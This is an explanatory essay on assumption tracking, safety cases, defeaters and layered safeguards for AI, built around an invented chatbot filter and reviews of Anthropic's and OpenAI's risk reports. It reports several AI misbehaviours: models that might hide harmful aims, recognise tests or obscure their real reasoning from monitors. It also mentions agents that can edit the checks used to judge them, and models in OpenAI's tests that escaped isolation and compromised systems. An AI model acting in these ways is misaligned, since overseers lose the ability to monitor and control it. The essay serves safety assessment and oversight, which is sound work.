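| Signal | The share of 400 blocked questions that specialists can match each month, and any dangerous answers that users or bounty hunters report. |
| Threshold | A share below 95%, or one confirmed dangerous answer to a question that fits no category. |
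| Response | Within one working day, engineers make the chatbot refuse questions on the affected topic. Specialists then add questions on it to the test set, and the refusals end when the filter passes the new test. |
| Owner | The head of model safety. |

The most important choice is the signal, which must be able to change while the filter keeps passing its test. The company cannot use a rerun of the original test, because the result would stay the same however much attackers changed their questions. The monthly sample contains only questions that the filter recognised, so the record also relies on reports from people who get past the filter.

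The 95% threshold is a compromise between missed warnings and false alarms. If the true share stayed at 97%, a monthly sample of 400 would fall below 95% by chance about one month in 100. A threshold of 96.5% would detect a real change sooner, but it would also raise a false alarm every few months, and staff would probably start to ignore it.

Writing down the response in advance also tests whether the company could carry it out. If engineers have not yet built a way to refuse questions on a single topic, the company has no basis for promising to do so within one working day. The company would learn this while filling in the record instead of during an incident.

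### Proposals for AI

A similar record could support the models researchers build to estimate AI risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Krystal Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. These models calculate the chance of harm from parameters such as how often criminals attempt an attack, how much skill each step takes and how well defences work. Each parameter depends on assumptions that may stop being true as attackers, defenders and AI systems change.

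Insurers can check a flood risk model against past floods, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. The workshop paper therefore presents tracking assumptions as a more manageable task. For each parameter, the people maintaining the model would record the assumptions, the evidence for them and their confidence in them. They would then watch incident databases, intelligence reports and AI usage logs for signs that an assumption had failed.

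Participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that events should trigger updates, not only a fixed schedule. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or the failure of a core assumption. A fixed schedule can be too slow when conditions change quickly and wasteful when they do not. But someone still has to notice these events, and participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up. The people who maintain a risk model may also lack access to the logs needed to detect a change.

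The workshop also suggested using sensitivity analysis to find the assumptions an estimate depends on most. The modeller varies one parameter across its plausible range and sees how far the final estimate moves. If it hardly moves, an error in that parameter matters less. This works only for assumptions that appear as numbers. An assumption such as "everyone goes through the filter" may not be a parameter at all, and varying the other numbers would not reveal it.

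The paper reports no trial of the tracking system it proposes. Josiah Dykstra, a security researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, makes a more demanding proposal in *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), also without reporting a trial. He writes about AI agents that change code or security settings faster than people can review the changes. He wants organisations to link each assumption to the claims that depend on it, then test whether anyone would notice if the assumption failed.

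In such a test, which Dykstra calls an *invalidation probe*, an auditor deliberately changes a condition, such as by updating software the system depends on, altering an agent's permissions, changing its instructions or cutting off some of its monitoring data. The organisation passes if it identifies the claims and evidence that no longer hold and reduces the agent's authority where necessary. Dykstra proposes two measures. *Evidence linkage* is whether someone can trace each claim to its evidence, its assumptions and a responsible person. *Invalidation latency* is how long the organisation takes after the change to recognise that its earlier understanding no longer applies.

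For the chatbot company, an auditor could disconnect the filter from a test copy of the chatbot and wait for somebody to raise the alarm. The company can work out how quickly that should happen. Without the filter, the yearly chance of an attack is about 10%, or 0.027% per day. At that rate, the company would use up its yearly tolerance of 0.1% in less than four days, so checking the connection once a month is far too rare.

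Such a probe resembles a fire drill, and is appealing because it tests the record-keeping itself. An organisation could have an excellent list of assumptions and still take weeks to notice that one had failed. Dykstra also points out that an agent may be able to edit the tests, logs or summaries that people use to judge it, so he wants the checks kept outside the agent's control, with stronger separation for more consequential actions. He calls his work "a framework, not a completed method", and leaves open how an organisation would detect most failed assumptions or work out which claims they affect.

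Plans for governing AI contain assumptions too. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared five American proposals from 2023 and 2024. These were OpenAI's description of its own approach, a plan from three civil society groups, an academic paper, California's proposed Senate Bill 1047 and a framework from a group of US senators. For each one, they asked which risks it treated as important, who would have to act, and whether the proposed measures could achieve its aims. They then inferred what would have to be true for the proposal to work.

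All five proposals assume that safety and risk management standards are necessary, and that developers, users and government need to share information. Four assume that government has enough technical talent, and four assume that there are outside auditors with the capacity and access to examine AI systems. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that this last assumption is fully true, citing research on auditors' lack of independence and poorly defined audit standards. The assumption has since become more important because independent audits are one of the four layers of the White House accord.

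Other assumptions belong to a single proposal. Only Senate Bill 1047 assumed that a developer could completely shut down a model and that a provider of computing power could completely cut off a customer. Knowing which proposal makes which assumption makes it easier to locate a disagreement. People may argue about the bill because they disagree about whether a complete shutdown is possible, which engineers could investigate.

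CSET has carried out this analysis, while tracking and probes remain proposals. It did not test whether the analysis improves policymakers' decisions. Narayanan and colleagues had to infer many of the assumptions, and they caution that authors who leave an assumption out of a proposal do not necessarily reject it. Some of their entries are value judgements, such as the view that government should have the main responsibility for oversight. No signpost can show that a value judgement has failed, so value judgements do not belong in the same record as claims about auditors. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish facts, capacities, mechanisms and values in an appendix but leave it to others to analyse fully how these interact.

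### Whether people can agree on what to record

An assumption record is useful only if the people filling it in mean roughly the same thing by "assumption", and they often do not. For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who build, manage or study machine-learning systems. They asked how each person identified and dealt with assumptions, then showed them passages from the documentation of the language models PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2.

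Some participants regarded assumptions as fixed starting points outside their technical work. One developer gave the example that numbers can model human behaviour, an assumption without which there would be no project. Teams tended to turn such assumptions into requirements or list them as limitations, and seldom examined them again. Other participants saw assumptions as part of particular technical or business decisions, such as treating an empty entry in a dataset as meaningless. These were easier to examine, but participants often did so only after a surprising result. One technical lead described going back to the data when a model performed much better than expected.

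A couple of participants had used assumption trackers. One said the trackers contained simple descriptions and the name of someone responsible, but rarely recorded why the team had made the assumption or what it affected. People also seldom updated documents after acting on an assumption. One technical lead rewrote his notes until they were short and clear, and then forgot what he had meant. A data scientist admitted to treating the safety reports that accompany language models as "terms and conditions".

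This is the best direct evidence on how such records work in AI companies and similar organisations, and it is discouraging but limited. Mothilal and colleagues chose participants for their experience, not to represent the profession, and 18 of the 22 worked in richer countries. Most of the discussion concerned ordinary machine-learning projects, where a false assumption usually does less harm than it would in a safety case. We cannot tell from the interviews how common these problems are, or whether a better tracker would reduce them.

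Specialists also disagree about whether an assumption can be a known fact. Jackson's K contains what engineers know to be true. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about the future, which may be a fact or a judgement. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes US military doctrine, which separates assumptions from facts, defined as statements "known to be true".

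A company can avoid much of this argument by asking whether the requirement would still follow if the statement were false. If it wouldn't, the statement belongs in the record, whether colleagues call it an assumption, a fact or a limitation. Mothilal and colleagues similarly recommend writing each assumption next to the conclusion it supports and explaining how it supports that conclusion. The "what relies on it" field records part of this information, and is probably the field that hurried employees would be most tempted to leave blank.

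Readers can also misread the confidence field. One scientist in the study replaced numerical confidence scores with "high", "medium" and "low" because colleagues saw meaning in the difference between 0.95 and 0.97, but the words also caused confusion. In the record above, "moderate" is useful mainly because it comes with a reason that readers can dispute.

### Assumptions that nobody lists

A more basic objection is that the most dangerous assumption may be the one nobody thinks to write down. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had not anticipated or had forgotten they were making. A company that keeps a tidy record of its assumptions may even become overconfident.

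Staff can find some missing assumptions by trying to derive R from K and S one step at a time, as in the runway example. Any fact they need that is not on the list is a missing assumption. They can also show the list to outsiders. Dewar suggests presenting it with the words "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites a newcomer to add something obvious. He says that some of the most critical hidden assumptions were found this way. Staff can also use a ready-made list, such as METR's checklist of assumptions, as a prompt.

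Staff should repeat the exercise after they change a plan, because the change can bring in new assumptions. Dewar describes a manufacturer that responds to a competitor by adopting novel machinery. It then depends on the machines arriving on time, and perhaps on interest rates staying stable for three years, neither of which mattered before. The chatbot company would also take on new assumptions if it replaced its filter with a better one from an outside supplier.

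Companies leave some assumptions off the list because writing them down is inconvenient. If an employee records that the company has little evidence for a safety claim, a court or a journalist might read it. Dykstra expects commercial competition and fear of liability to encourage companies to leave out what they do not know. Participants in the AI risk workshop suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose risks in good faith before they have a fix. This could help, but lawmakers would have to write the protection narrowly so that a company could not disclose a serious weakness and then do nothing about it.

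None of this will produce a complete list of assumptions. Dykstra accepts that his method turns only some unknown problems into known ones. Companies therefore also need hedges that work whichever assumption fails. If the chatbot company can withdraw its model within an hour, it does not have to predict why it might need to. But withdrawing the model cannot recover a stolen copy or an answer that an attacker has already saved.

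### The cost of long lists

A company that searches thoroughly for its assumptions may find far more than it can monitor. Dewar estimates that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds, most of them as safe as the assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow. If the chatbot company listed 200 and spent an hour a month checking each, the work would take more than one full-time employee. If each signal also had a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, staff would have about two false alarms a month to investigate and might miss a real alarm among them.

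The usual reply is to watch only the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Checking ten of these would take the company ten hours a month and produce a false alarm about once every ten months. Dykstra likewise wants organisations to make critical assumptions visible without trying to record every background belief.

This reply depends on sorting the list correctly. Staff can judge fairly well whether an assumption is load-bearing by removing it from the derivation and checking whether R still follows. Judging whether an assumption is vulnerable is harder, especially for the people who relied on it in their design. A programmer might reasonably think that an aircraft moving along a runway must have turning wheels, but a pilot who had landed in heavy rain would know that wheels can slide over water without turning. The company should therefore let people with experience of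 the conditions decide which load-bearing assumptions are safe to ignore. For the filter, these are people who have spent time trying to get past one.

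## Safety cases and what outside reviewers found in them

In a safety case, a company sets out its full reasoning for a conclusion so that a regulator or reviewer can look for weak steps. A list of assumptions shows what might overturn the conclusion, but not why anyone should accept it.

### How a case fits together

Engineers build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, and the *top-level claim* is the one the whole case is meant to support. Smaller claims support it, and the smallest rest directly on evidence such as test results or records of use. The arguments explain why evidence justifies a claim, or why several small claims together justify a larger one. Engineers also state their assumptions and the *scope* of the case, meaning the version of the system, the use and the period it covers.

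*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from a published template for AI and cyberattacks. One claim is that if someone uses the model to carry out a new kind of attack, the company will notice and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the company takes the model offline within one more day.

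The sum is right, but the argument also needs a statement that nothing else takes time. Barrett and colleagues call this kind of supporting statement a *side-claim*. If managers took two days to approve the revised case before the last time limit began, all three smaller claims could be true and the model would still be online on the ninth day.

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model can be trusted not to do it. The chatbot company could not rule out that its model would help a novice, so it has to argue from safeguards. Its top-level claim might be that releasing version 4 of the chatbot on the company's website for six months keeps the chance of enabling a biological attack at or below 1 in 1,000 per year. With the same invented figures as before, four claims would support it:

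1. Every question and draft answer on the website passes through the filter. *Evidence:* each day, engineers send marked test questions through every connection to the model.
2. The filter fails on at most 1 in 10,000 of attackers' questions. *Evidence:* it blocked 30,000 independent test questions without a failure.
3. About ten attackers a year will try, each will ask about 100 questions, and one in 100 would succeed with free help. *Evidence:* the specialists' estimates.
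4. Nobody can run the model anywhere else. *Evidence:* access records and a security audit.

The argument runs the calculation that set the filter's limit in reverse, from the failure rate to a yearly chance of an attack of about 1 in 1,000. The side-claim is that the four claims cover every way the chatbot could enable an attack. A reviewer would probably start with the side-claim, since it holds only if nobody has overlooked such a way.

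The evidence for the second claim supports it only if attackers' questions resemble the specialists', an assumption that belongs to K in Zave and Jackson's formula. If the company lets a partner build an app on the model in the fourth month, that app falls outside the case's scope, however good the filter is.

### Recording and settling doubts

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence in a safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in assurance, made the search for defeaters a central part of Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues applied to AI. Staff record each defeater against the part of the case that it affects, and then investigate it. If they refute it, the claim stands. If they sustain it, they have to change the system or the argument. The chatbot company's record might look like this:

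| Defeater | Claim | What staff found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's developers may have seen the test questions. | 2 | Nobody on their team had opened the file before the test. | Refuted |
| An old mobile app may still connect directly to the model. | 1 | It did. Engineers closed the connection and added it to the daily test. | Sustained, then fixed |
| The specialists may have underestimated the number of attackers. | 3 | No evidence available before release could settle this. | Residual doubt |

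Under Assurance 2.0, a claim counts as unsupported while any doubt affecting it (a "defeater") remains open, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. A company therefore cannot release a model on the grounds that most of the doubts turned out to be harmless. It can accept a doubt as residual, but someone must assess the resulting risk and agree to bear it.

Barrett and colleagues ran into a circular problem with the cyberattack template. The template relies on monitoring after release because a model cannot be tested for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. But if any doubt remains about the monitoring, someone has to estimate the harm from attacks it would miss, which are those same unforeseen attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from an attack, but they do not develop this suggestion.

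They also suggest first investigating defeaters that are likely to be right, easy to check and damaging to the case. Their checklist for finding defeaters includes logical faults, such as using "uplift" in a stricter sense at the top of the case than at the bottom. Another is circularity, as when the designers of a test assumed that AI systems lack the ability they were testing for.

### What ten good claims add up to

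Suppose a case depends on ten claims, and its authors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, their confidence that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

In practice the claims are usually related, because several of them depend on the same team, budget or test method. For example, ten claims might each be false in five of 100 equally likely scenarios. If all ten are false in the same five scenarios, the case fails only in those five, and confidence in it can be 95%. If no two claims are ever false together, the case fails in 50 scenarios, and confidence can be only 50%. Someone who knows nothing about how the claims are related can therefore say only that their confidence should be between 50% and 95%.

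The lower figure comes from adding up the doubts, here ten times 5%, and subtracting the total from 100%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this "sum of doubts" method, but the lower bound holds even if the claims are not independent.

They tried both methods on the seven-day claim, which has seven components, counting side-claims. They assigned illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% to the evidence for the three smaller claims. Multiplying all seven components gave an overall confidence of about 20%. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gave a figure below zero, which they rounded up to zero. They calculated that, with either method, 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would require about 99.3% confidence in every component. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future events, and these seven components are only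 a small part of a full case.

The calculation also penalises thorough authors. Each additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so an author who splits a vague claim into five careful ones may get a lower figure than one who leaves it vague. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors adjust the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues point out that such adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

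Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. AI developers would have to make sure the arguments are independent, because two arguments that both assume the model behaves the same in tests as in use could fail together.

A further difficulty is that many of the starting probabilities are judgements. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method by having language models play all the experts, so that others could rerun the exercise and read the reasoning. This makes an estimate easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues present the method as worth investigating further.

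Low confidence in an argument matters most when the conclusion is a very small risk. Suppose the chatbot company is 95% confident in its case, and the yearly chance of an attack would be 1 in 10 if the case were wrong. The overall chance is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006

or 6 in 1,000, six times what the company said it would accept. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken, so a better filter would hardly change it. The company would do more good by looking for mistakes in the argument.

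Bloomfield and Rushby advise caution with such percentages and recommend them mainly for less critical systems. Barrett and colleagues still recommend estimating them, because doing so makes people examine each step and decide which doubts matter. That seems the right use, since the final percentage is too sensitive to guesses to determine whether to release a system, but the calculation can show staff which doubt to investigate next.

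### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the case was full of errors and that a careful one would have exposed the fire hazard. He blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for some 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

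Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees a general weakness in safety cases, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues accept that people who write AI safety cases will reason this way. A developer might, for instance, test a model's hacking ability on tasks that are unlikely to bring it out. The remedy they take from Bloomfield and Rushby is to let the writers make the strongest case they can and have other people attack it, much as a court relies on opposing lawyers. The writers first search for defeaters themselves, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues from outside the team then attack the case, followed by outside organisations,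 and the writers revise it after each round.

The evidence for this remedy is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved said this was partly because the reviewers were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

The comparison with a court is also incomplete, because opposing lawyers answer to a judge and either side can demand documents from the other. In an AI company, the same managers who want to release a model may decide when a doubt has been settled, and outside critics see only what the company gives them. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave criticised the adviser for failing to challenge the safety case.

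### Criticism from safety engineers

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to make the people writing them look for danger. Some AI researchers have since proposed that reviewers read a risk case alongside each safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, objects that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. The York researchers give this as one of several examples of AI specialists borrowing terms from safety engineering without the practice behind them. Another is the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues used, which goes straight from evidence to the claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, with no argument connecting the two.

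The York researchers' main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. These cases concern the decision to release a finished model, so the developer in effect argues that the model is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. An aircraft maker's case for safety rests on decisions made throughout the design as well as on tests, such as checking what happens when birds hit an engine. The researchers want AI developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. It could then influence choices such as whether to change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

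This would give a safety case more influence than it has in the week before a release. Developers would still have to rely heavily on tests, because nobody can yet predict how a model will behave from choices about its training. The York researchers also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in nuclear power and aviation, and that this justification weakens if they leave out the methods those industries use.

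Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York researchers reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. Both sides worry about "paper safety", in which a company produces a document that merely approves what it already planned to do.

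Language models could make it easier for a company to look safe on paper. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but a company in a hurry can now generate a coherent document that nobody there fully understands. They propose that whoever approves a release should write a statement of what they do and do not understand, and back it up by explaining the case, predicting how the system will behave and responding to challenges. They worked through the idea for a fictional robotics company and designed tests for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken the tests yet.

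### METR's checklist for Anthropic

Anthropic's policy once promised an "affirmative case" for any model passing a threshold that none had yet reached. As practice, the company wrote one in 2025 about Claude Opus 4, which was already in use. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that they called it a "risk report" because it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that the risk met a level set in advance. The name is accurate, but it leaves readers who accept the whole argument to decide whether a "very low" risk is low enough.

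The report is about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It makes three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. These claims were not thought to be enough, so the report also examines nine routes to catastrophe separately. An internal team reviewed the report, and so did METR, which had access to the unredacted text.

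According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers sent Anthropic ten assumptions that they expected the report's argument to depend on, and asked it to confirm or deny each one with a short explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability related to Anthropic's thresholds. Another was that METR knew everything Anthropic knew that was essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and sought interviews with employees who had not seen them.

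In one checklist answer, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because part of the safety argument relied on people reading the model's reasoning, and a model that learns to write acceptable reasoning may stop writing down its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

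The interviews were a weaker check. METR was able to interview only one employee, who did not substantially contradict Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The checklist answers remain unpublished.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. In an earlier draft of its review, it had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and in the final version it listed 9 and 3. Some of the remaining issues were new, so more than eleven of the original ones had gone. The three significant issues did not change METR's overall view:

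- Opus 4 might have harmful aims that it did not express in its written reasoning.
- It might recognise tests more often than Anthropic allowed for.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

METR also wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, so that readers would know which findings would change the conclusion. The falling count shows that the review improved the report, but not that it made the model safer. However, Bowman and colleagues say the exercise also led Anthropic to revise its account of the threats and to change its training to make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

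### Right conclusion, weak argument

Anthropic published its next report of this kind, on Claude Opus 4.6, after releasing the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the version of 11 February, and METR reviewed a revised version in March. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how reliably the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful goals and behaviour, would reveal a problem. METR thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

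METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer could reasonably use that evidence in March, but the company could not have had it when it decided to release the model.

In May 2026, METR went further in its review of another Anthropic report, this time on the risk that AI could automate research and development. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

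METR would probably have rejected the conclusion about automated R&D in Anthropic's risk report on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. Anthropic planned changes in response. METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for those planned changes, but kept its finding that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

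METR could find the miscounted answer because Anthropic had written out its argument and shown the survey behind it. If the company had announced only that its experts considered the risk very low, METR could not have checked the count. This is good evidence that explicit arguments make some mistakes easier to find. It is much weaker evidence on whether they lead to safer decisions, because the reviews came after the models were in use, METR had no power to withdraw the models, and there is no similar company without risk reports for comparison.

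METR's repeated agreement that risk was low is also weaker support for the reports than it may seem, because in March and May part of its confidence came from what the models had so far failed to do rather than from the reports. A weak argument does little harm while other evidence supports the same conclusion. But if a model could cause a catastrophe, the company would need a sound argument before release, because waiting to see what happens would be dangerous.

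### Longer reports and less visible evidence

Anthropic organised the misalignment section of its August 2026 report around eight numbered claims, with a list of limitations and a review by Claude, its own model. One claim explicitly states the usual side-claim, that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies throughout a model's behaviour, is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four smaller claims support it, and none is stated more strongly than "unlikely". Several modest arguments can legitimately combine into a strong one, but this depends on how independent they are, as in the earlier arithmetic.

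*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, notes that Anthropic's report runs to 186 pages and raises the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its assessment of risk from known chemical and biological weapons. At the chatbot company, such a gap would disprove the claim that every question passes through the filter. A reviewer is unlikely to find it by reading the argument, so somebody has to send test questions through the system and check that they reach the filter.

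What reviewers can find also depends on how much access they have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes in summary that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

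METR had extensive private data for the section on automated research, and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR formed its own view of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, instead of only checking Anthropic's argument. A reviewer who starts from the evidence is less likely to be limited by what the company chose to discuss. METR had tried this approach with four developers earlier in the year, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

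METR's greater access did not extend to the public. In 2025, Anthropic made fairly small redactions to its own report, and METR considered them justified. In the October 2026 assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it had to leave out. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

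Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could itself increase risk. But outsiders can then read METR's conclusion without seeing how METR reached it. One remedy would be to give the same evidence to a second reviewer, chosen by someone other than the company, and publish any disagreement between the two reviewers.

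## Dependencies between safeguards, evidence and decisions

Some conclusions in a safety case may need to be reopened after it is reviewed, for example because an engineer updates a filter or a tester notices that many of the test questions were near-copies of each other. Staff can work out which conclusions are affected only if they recorded what each one depended on, and how.

### Order, evidence and shared cause

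In a dependency of *order*, one task cannot start until another ends. For example, the chatbot company cannot release version 5 until its testers have run the filter test, so a delay in the test also delays the release. Once the test is over, the dependency no longer constrains the release.

In a dependency of *evidence*, a conclusion holds only while the result behind it holds. The company can claim that its filter fails on at most 1 in 10,000 questions only while it uses the filter that the testers examined. This dependency lasts as long as anyone relies on the claim. Staff should record it next to the claim, with the exact versions of the filter and the test set. If either changes, the change counts as an open defeater until they retest the filter.

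In a dependency of *shared cause*, one event disables two safeguards that do not otherwise depend on each other. If the company built its filter and its account monitoring from the same language model, a phrasing that confuses that model may get past both. A project plan has no arrow between the two safeguards, so it does not show the problem. The company needs a separate list of everything that each cause could disable.

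| Kind | Example of an entry | What a change should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Release of version 5 waits for the filter test | Move the release date |
| Evidence | "At most 1 in 10,000" rests on filter 5.2 and the September test set | Mark the claim and the release decision as unsupported, then retest |
| Shared cause | The filter and account monitoring use the same language model | When a trick gets past one, try it on the other the same day |

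A company that records only the order in which tasks are completed can wrongly conclude that a safeguard has passed its test. Suppose testers finish testing a chatbot's filter on Monday and a planner marks the task complete. On Thursday an engineer adjusts the filter so that it blocks fewer harmless questions, and on Friday the company releases the chatbot. The company completed the tasks in the right order, but it released a version of the filter that had not passed the test.

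### Three layers with one weak spot

Companies often answer doubts about one safeguard by adding others. Suppose the chatbot has three layers of protection: the model's trained refusal, the filter, and account monitoring, through which staff suspend users whose questions form a suspicious pattern. Each layer, on its own, fails to stop 5% of attackers. (These figures are again invented.) If the failures are independent, the share of attackers who get past all three is

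0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%, one attacker in 8,000. The company worked out earlier that it has to stop 99 attackers out of 100, so it seems to have eighty times the protection it needs.

Now suppose that one percentage point of each layer's 5% comes from a common cause, such as a language that all three handle badly. The common cause defeats every layer at once for 1% of attackers. For the other 99%, each layer fails about 4.04% of the time, which keeps its total at 5%. The share who get past all three is then

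0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³ ≈ 0.0101

or about 1%, some eighty times the earlier figure. The apparent margin has gone, although each layer still stops 95% of attackers when testers examine it alone.

Reliability engineers call the fraction of a part's failures that come from a common cause its *beta factor*. In the example it is 20%, and even a much smaller one makes a difference:

| Failures with a common cause | Attackers who get past all three layers | Compared with independent layers |
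|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | – |
| 1% | 0.06% | 5 times |
| 10% | 0.51% | 41 times |
| 20% | 1.01% | 80 times |
| All | 5% | 400 times |

The same formula shows where effort would help. If engineers halved the independent failures of all three layers, or added a fourth layer with the same weak spot, about 1% of attackers would still get through. Halving the common cause would halve that share. Engineers could do this by training the filter on the neglected language, or by having the monitoring team look at payment details and the timing of questions as well as the text.

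Testing each layer separately will not reveal a common cause of failure. The company has to send the same attacks through all three layers and count how often they fail together. In 1,000 attacks, it should expect about ten joint failures if there is a common cause and most likely none if there isn't, so even a fairly small test can distinguish the two cases. If none of the attacks target the weak spot, though, the layers will look independent even when they aren't.

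Frontier model developers also rely on layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes "defense in depth" from training to release, with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections for the public product. How much protection each layer adds depends on what it shares with the others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges (access rights that stay switched on). Both steps limit how much an intruder, human or AI, can reach through one weakness.

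A model's chain of thought is harder to remove as a common cause of failure. Evaluators, incident investigators and OpenAI's monitors all read it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and argued that companies should avoid developments that make this worse for as long as safety relies on monitoring. If a model stopped writing down its real reasons, a company could lose much of its monitoring and some of its test evidence at the same time.

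### OpenAI's gates for training

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the company's models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks.

On 28 September it published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the fullest example so far of gates for AI development. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from how its attempts score. Models now often carry out these tasks by operating real software, so they can do harm long before release. OpenAI thinks that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. 卜,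 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the steps:

1. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone outside the team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, among them the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
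4. During training, the run pauses automatically if an urgent safety alert goes unanswered for too long.
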